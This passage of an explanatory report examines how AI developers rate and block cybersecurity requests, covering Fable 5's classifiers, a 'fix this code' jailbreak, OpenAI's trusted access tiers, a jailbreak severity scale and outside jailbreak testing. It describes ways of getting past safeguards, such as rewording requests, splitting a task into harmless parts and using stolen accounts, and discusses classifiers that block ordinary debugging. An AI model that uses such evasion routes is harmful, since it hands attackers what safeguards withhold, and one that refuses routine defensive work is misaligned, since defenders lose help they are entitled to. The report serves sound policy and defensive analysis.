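| Also write exploits for them | Meaningful | Refusal or a general explanation |
| Also find targets and run the exploits | Full or near-full | Refusal |

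The ratings on the other dimensions can change as well. Writing an exploit, for example, usually takes more expertise than checking syntax.

The levels describe how much of an attacker's work remains, but not how hard that work is for a particular attacker. An expert who can write the exploit in an afternoon may gain nearly as much from the list of vulnerabilities as from the finished exploit. The framework tries to account for this by considering technical complexity separately, but that dimension measures the expertise in the model's response, not what the user already knows. Linder and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between the two in future, though a single request rarely reveals it.

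### Testing both approaches on a repair

Suppose the library's programmer pastes in her code and asks a model to fix it. Under safe-completion, a two-line patch would probably score close to 1 for both helpfulness and safety, because it does what she asked and contains no instructions for an attack. But the woman who wants to see her neighbour's record would receive the same patch, which would show her the missing check.

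To score the patch accurately, the grader would need to estimate how much this discovery helps an attacker. That depends on how many libraries use the software and how many have already fixed it, and the patch contains neither fact. A cautious grader could lower the safety score whenever a patch reveals a serious flaw. The model would then learn to avoid fixing the most dangerous bugs, which defenders most need fixed.

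A more general answer is safer than a patch but doesn't solve the problem. If the model only advised the programmer to make sure that every page checks who is asking, she would still have to find the faulty page herself. A general answer can be useful for most questions about history or chemistry, but a code repair doesn't work if it leaves out the important lines.

Safe-completion is more useful for deciding what should accompany the patch. A model can supply the corrected code and decline to write an exploit. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra takes roughly this approach. It can review code for security and patch it, but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits. In OpenAI's own tests without trusted access, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests for such exploits. Separate filters around the model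 may account for some of these refusals, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of safe-completion.

In the Fable case, this rule would allow the model to fix Amazon's code but might stop it from writing the scripts that caused the dispute. A test for a patch can also serve as a proof of concept, however, and if the model refuses to write the test, the library's programmer will find it harder to confirm that her repair works.

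The framework leads to a similar result. Linder and colleagues' closest example is a request to scan a company's private code for vulnerabilities and propose fixes. Experts rated this "quite common" among legitimate users. If they also thought it contributed little to an attack, carried low risk and had moderate defensive benefit, two of the three sample policies would probably allow it.

The strictest policy is harder to interpret because the paper describes it inconsistently. The paper says the policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, but a table of examples shows it refusing a request with exactly those ratings. A developer would have to resolve this inconsistency before using the policy, because many ordinary repairs could fall at this boundary.

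Both approaches would therefore probably permit "fix this code", whether or not the request included the word "security". They would also treat a plain request for a security review more leniently than Fable did. This would make the safeguards more consistent, because replacing one routine instruction with another would no longer change the decision much. But an attacker could still learn about a flaw from its fix.

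The two approaches differ more if the user admits to planning an attack. OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse, while the framework rates the request the same as before. A developer could easily combine them by refusing anyone who openly states a harmful purpose and judging everyone else's requests by their content. The extra rule would inconvenience few legitimate users, but it would stop only careless attackers.

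### Expert judgement and divided tasks

Experts don't always agree on the ratings. Linder and colleagues found only minor disagreement about how much a request contributes to an attack. Their experts differed more over how often legitimate users make a request, because each relied on experience in particular workplaces. The experts also disagreed about whether extracting data from a certain Windows file requires one to three years of security experience or three to ten.

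The researchers recommend using real data, which could improve the frequency ratings. They also suggest that comparing how often attackers and defenders make a request may be more useful than counting defenders' requests alone. This comparison is essentially the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, and the ratio is probably close to 1 for a plain repair request.

"Fix this code" is particularly hard to rate in advance because almost all of the request's content is in the attached code. Repairing a hobbyist's website carries very different risks from repairing software that controls hospital equipment. Under the framework, contribution ratings should reflect the most helpful role a response could reasonably play in an attack. Applying this standard strictly to widely used public software could make even a routine patch look like a serious contribution, but applying it loosely would miss patches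 that reveal a flaw thousands of organizations haven't fixed.

A service with millions of users can't ask experts to rate every request, so it would need a classifier trained on their ratings. That classifier could learn to react to words like "exploit" instead of the technical content. Training on several wordings of each request, as Karne did with a guard model, might reduce this problem, but the framework alone doesn't prevent it. Safe-completion has a similar weakness because its training also relies on automated graders. Those graders have more information, though, since they receive the answer as well as the request.

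Splitting a task into separate requests weakens both approaches because each part can be safe and useful on its own. In safe-completion training, every part could earn a high reward, even if the complete set of answers would have earned none. Under the framework, every part could receive a low rating for its contribution to an attack. Linder and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 campaign as an example. In their view, individual requests could look minor and still provide decisive parts of an attack together, so the failure didn't come from misjudging any one dimension.

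They conclude that rating individual requests is necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining it with checks across a user's requests. In its security planning for Astra, OpenAI similarly assumes that users may combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools, and it assesses the risk of the whole operation as well as the individual answers.

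## Safeguards in deployed systems and what they cost

A company that sells access to a model has to decide which requests to block, usually knowing little about who will send them. Anthropic and OpenAI both block some legitimate security work for the general public and relax the safeguards for users they have vetted. As a result, ordinary users have some requests refused, and defenders who can't pass the vetting don't get the relaxed safeguards.

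### What Fable 5 blocks on purpose

Shortly after Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a four-category list of the cybersecurity work it wants the model's classifiers to block or allow.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, hiding an intrusion, removing stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
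| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws, reading logs | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

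When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all of Fable's users, including people who never work with code, so the rate among security workers was presumably much higher.

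These categories are hard to apply to the request "fix this code". Suppose three programmers each paste in a file with that request. The first file contains a simple fault, so the request is benign. The second contains a vulnerability that several other models would find, so the request is low-risk dual use. The third contains a subtle vulnerability that only Fable can find, so Anthropic wants to block the request. Nobody can tell the three requests apart until a model has examined the code. A classifier that reads the model's answer is more likely to tell them apart, but it would have to estimate whether other models could have found the same flaw.

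Anthropic also distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they let through. In a minor jailbreak, the request that gets past the classifiers is inside the safety margin or only a little beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it. In the library example, a minor jailbreak might get Fable to point out the missing check, while a narrow harmful one might get it to write an exploit for that type of flaw. With a universal jailbreak, the user could also get malware and help hiding the break-in.

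Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor, including Amazon's. It expects people to find more and thinks making any model immune is probably impossible. A wide margin also makes minor jailbreaks more common, because the classifiers block more harmless requests that users can then find ways to get through.

### The classifier added in June

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate.

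The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on one technique. Anthropic has not said how many prompts it used, what code they contained or how closely they resembled the classifier's training examples. Karne's retrained guard did much worse on unfamiliar collections of requests than on the benchmarks it was trained on, so Anthropic's classifier may also do worse when a user words the request differently.

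A classifier's recall also means little without its false-positive rate. A classifier that blocked every request to repair code would stop the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's classifier can't be that crude, since the company still lists debugging as benign and people still use Fable for programming. It presumably takes the attached code or the model's answer into account. But attackers are so rare that even a small rise in false positives would affect many more programmers than there are attackers.

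The figure also does not measure how many attacks the classifier prevents. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, most of what the new classifier blocks is harmless, even when the classifier works as planned.

### Moussouris's objection

Moussouris had predicted that any fix would slow defenders down, and in July she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it had. Defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging, she wrote, and some of it now went to a weaker model instead of Fable. Attackers could still use open-weight models, foreign models or GPT-5.5. She also thought that other American companies would adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid facing export controls themselves.

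She compared this with the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. As a result, browsers and web services shipped weak encryption, which made it easy for attackers to steal data. She wants companies to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

Anthropic's admission supports her main point, although neither she nor Anthropic measured how much time defenders lost. The switch to Opus 4.8 probably doesn't hinder defenders much on easy problems, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable did in Amazon's report. That finding also weakens the case for the classifier, because blocking Fable protects little if the replacement gives the same answer.

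The safeguards hinder defenders most with flaws that Fable can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic also has the most reason to keep those flaws from attackers. A better classifier can reduce pointless interruptions, but it can't resolve this conflict, because defenders and attackers want the same answer.

Anthropic has since moved some way toward Moussouris's position. Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1, lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, according to its *System Card* (2026). Under this rule, Amazon's request for a security review would generally be allowed, and the difference between "review" and "fix" would matter much less.

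Fable 5.1 is better at cyber work than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Fable 5 launched before the June classifier, so Anthropic seems to have more than reversed the increase that Moussouris complained about. However, Anthropic defines a false positive here as blocking a use the classifier was not intended to block. If that excludes harmless requests that Anthropic blocks deliberately, users may have noticed less improvement than the comparison suggests.

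### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI began its trusted access programme in February 2026, along with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's solution was to check users and would place fewer restrictions on those it approved, but it still prohibited stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing.

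By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a proof of concept for a published vulnerability. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got either a notice that a filter had flagged the chat or a refusal with safer suggestions, such as a program that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server, but it declined to test the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, also prepared the live test.

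The notice for ordinary users included advice to "try rephrasing your request" if they thought the flag was wrong. This is sensible advice for a programmer who has innocently used an alarming word, but an attacker can also infer from it that the wording may have caused the block.

On August 10, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, including code review, malware analysis and checking patches. It removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place, so Sol still declines some requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. It gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer of these requests.

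To compare them, OpenAI sent the models requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one exploit.

| Model and access | What OpenAI relaxes | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | The filters around the model | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Some trained refusals | 57.3% |
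| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Most trained refusals of these requests | 95.0% |

This is OpenAI's own test of how often a model responds. A response doesn't necessarily contain a working exploit, and the test can't show whether real users have permission for what they ask.

Removing the filters made almost no difference on requests this advanced, because Sol's refusal training stopped nearly all of the same requests. The filters in Saebo and colleagues' tests may also have blocked requests that refusal training would have stopped anyway. Blue's main benefit must come from more ordinary defensive work, for which OpenAI's announcement gives no comparable figure.

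Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber differ mainly in how readily they comply with requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench under the standard step limit.

The specialised model has still been useful to defenders. OpenAI used it to find two flaws in V8 that attackers could have combined, and reported them to Google, which has released a fix. OpenAI also found over 400 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system.

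It is less clear what Red still blocks. In May, OpenAI listed credential theft, malware deployment and exploitation of other people's systems among the activities its safeguards would still block for trusted users. The August announcement has no such list for Red and instead describes conditions on the account, including identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal statements that the work is authorized.

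### Stolen accounts, insiders and people left out

With trusted access, the safeguards depend less on how a request is worded and more on who seems to be sending it. An attacker who takes over an approved account therefore gets that user's permissions. Since September 1, OpenAI has required every individual Daybreak account to log in with a hardware security key, a small device, so a stolen password alone is not enough.

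A hardware key does not help once an attacker controls a computer that is already logged in. It also may not protect the access keys that programs use, and the activist in Anthropic's misuse report relied on such keys. Monitoring might detect a sudden change in how an account is used, but a thief who takes over a penetration tester's account can ask for exploits without the requests looking unusual.

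Insiders are even harder to stop because they pass the identity check with their real identities. An employee of an approved security company might use GPT-5.6-Cyber to attack a business that never hired the company. OpenAI advises its customers to specify which systems the model may access and which actions it may take, and to enforce those limits with technical permissions. This works well against carelessness, but less well if the dishonest employee sets the permissions.

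In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio called the two tiers a good first step but argued that enforcement has to happen in the customer's own infrastructure. A company can restrict which machines an agent can reach, whatever the user asks for. Such limits also help if the agent does something its user didn't intend, a risk that OpenAI acknowledges is greater with reduced safeguards. But they don't protect outsiders from a user who controls the infrastructure.

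More people are getting indirect access too. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build the Daybreak models into products and services for their own customers. This brings the models to defenders who would never apply for access, but OpenAI must then rely partly on those companies to notice misuse by their staff or customers.

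Monitoring for misuse can conflict with confidentiality, because some businesses insist that an AI developer keep none of their data. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system in September that automatically monitors use without keeping these customers' data. It could catch an insider who makes an openly harmful request. But detecting a plan spread over several weeks would probably require some record of the earlier requests.

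Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many trusted accounts attackers have stolen or insiders have misused, so it's hard to judge how well these controls work.

Some legitimate defenders can't get trusted access. Moussouris expects that most of the organisations in greatest need of AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. The library's programmer might be a volunteer with no employer to vouch for her and no lawyer to check what she is signing.

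The companies have made access somewhat easier. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, and offers selected maintainers of important open-source projects its tool for finding and fixing flaws. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a recently expanded verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, published on November 9, 2026. But Anthropic probably helped the volunteer more with Fable 5.1, when it stopped requiring an application to search source code for flaws.

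### A scale for jailbreaks

During the June dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (no practical concern) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

The draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other models. Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

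The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which the assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no way to fix the problem soon. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, no matter how easy the technique is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it just before then, when no other tool could, would have been severe because it would have given attackers something new. The same jailbreak with the same result would be CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

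### Scoring the June case

Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a CJS score for "fix this code". The scores in the next table are inferences from the draft rules and the public accounts of Amazon's test.

| Axis | Likely score | Main evidence | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, higher on Sacks's account | Every model Anthropic tried reproduced the one exploit demonstration | Yes, and it decides the result |
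| Breadth | Low to moderate | The instruction exposed several flaws, but nobody has shown that it works for other kinds of attack | Yes |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moderate | The prompt took no skill, but the researchers turned the output into scripts in several manual steps | Yes |
| Discoverability | High | Programmers type the instruction every day | Hardly |

If Anthropic is right about capability gain, the June case was CJS-0 and the other three scores don't matter. If Sacks is right that the bypass gave access to Mythos's abilities, the score for capability gain could be high, and the prompt's simplicity would make the jailbreak more serious. The scale therefore doesn't settle the dispute. That would still take an experiment like the one Mowshowitz suggested.

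The draft gives little weight to the government's strongest argument, that a safeguard so easy to get around might fail on something worse. It scores what a jailbreak is known to provide, and a first report may reveal only a small part of what the jailbreak can provide. A model can't repair flaws without finding them, so the underlying problem is hard to fix, and the assessors could raise the level for that reason. However, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks. It is also unclear whether the assessors could raise the level at all if the scoring had stopped at zero.

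Because capability gain is measured against other models, the release of any capable model with weak safeguards lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks of every other model. This is reasonable for deciding which problem to fix first, because an attacker will use the easiest tool. But if every developer judged its own safeguards this way, the weakest safeguards on the market would gradually become the standard.

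So far, developers have mostly applied the scale themselves. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would give outsiders a standard to cite in these disputes, particularly if someone other than the developer assigned the score.

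The industry may be moving toward a common standard. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

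### What outsiders have checked

Most of the figures above come from companies testing their own products. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran the most important outside check of Fable 5, but its favourable verdict is public only through Anthropic's account. CAISI doesn't seem to have published its methods, how many attempts it made or how often the safeguards blocked harmless work.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an independent comparison by FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. This is good evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards were stronger than those of two major competitors in July. But FAR.AI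 tested deliberate attempts to get help with an attack, rather than plain requests to repair code.

Outside groups have also tested newer models, though the published results cover other dangers more than hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a jailbreak attack succeeds in one attempt. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

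A model can also resist attacks well because it refuses too much. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index on December 1 that tries to account for this by measuring both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public evaluations with a new test of common adversarial techniques. Someone could adapt this approach to debugging by sending models both ordinary repair requests and requests from people trying to find exploitable flaws. As with Karne's experiments, the difficulty would be deciding how to label two requests that look the same.

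### The November release pause

Anthropic continued to release models while it worked on these problems. In November, it kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 and again reserved the less restricted Mythos version for users it had vetted, but it changed this approach three weeks later.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development. The pause covers new models, so it doesn't withdraw Fable 5.2.

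For Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic dealt with imperfect classifiers by widening the safety margin and accepting more false alarms. As models improve, a mistake can do more harm, so the company has to block more legitimate work to avoid one. At some point it may be better to delay the release, but then everyone loses the new model's help, including defenders who would never have triggered a classifier. Moussouris's objection also applies here if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

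*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the pause, also called for laws requiring companies to test and audit their models and to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators, who could use that access to count how often its classifiers interrupt ordinary debugging and how often a reworded request gets through.
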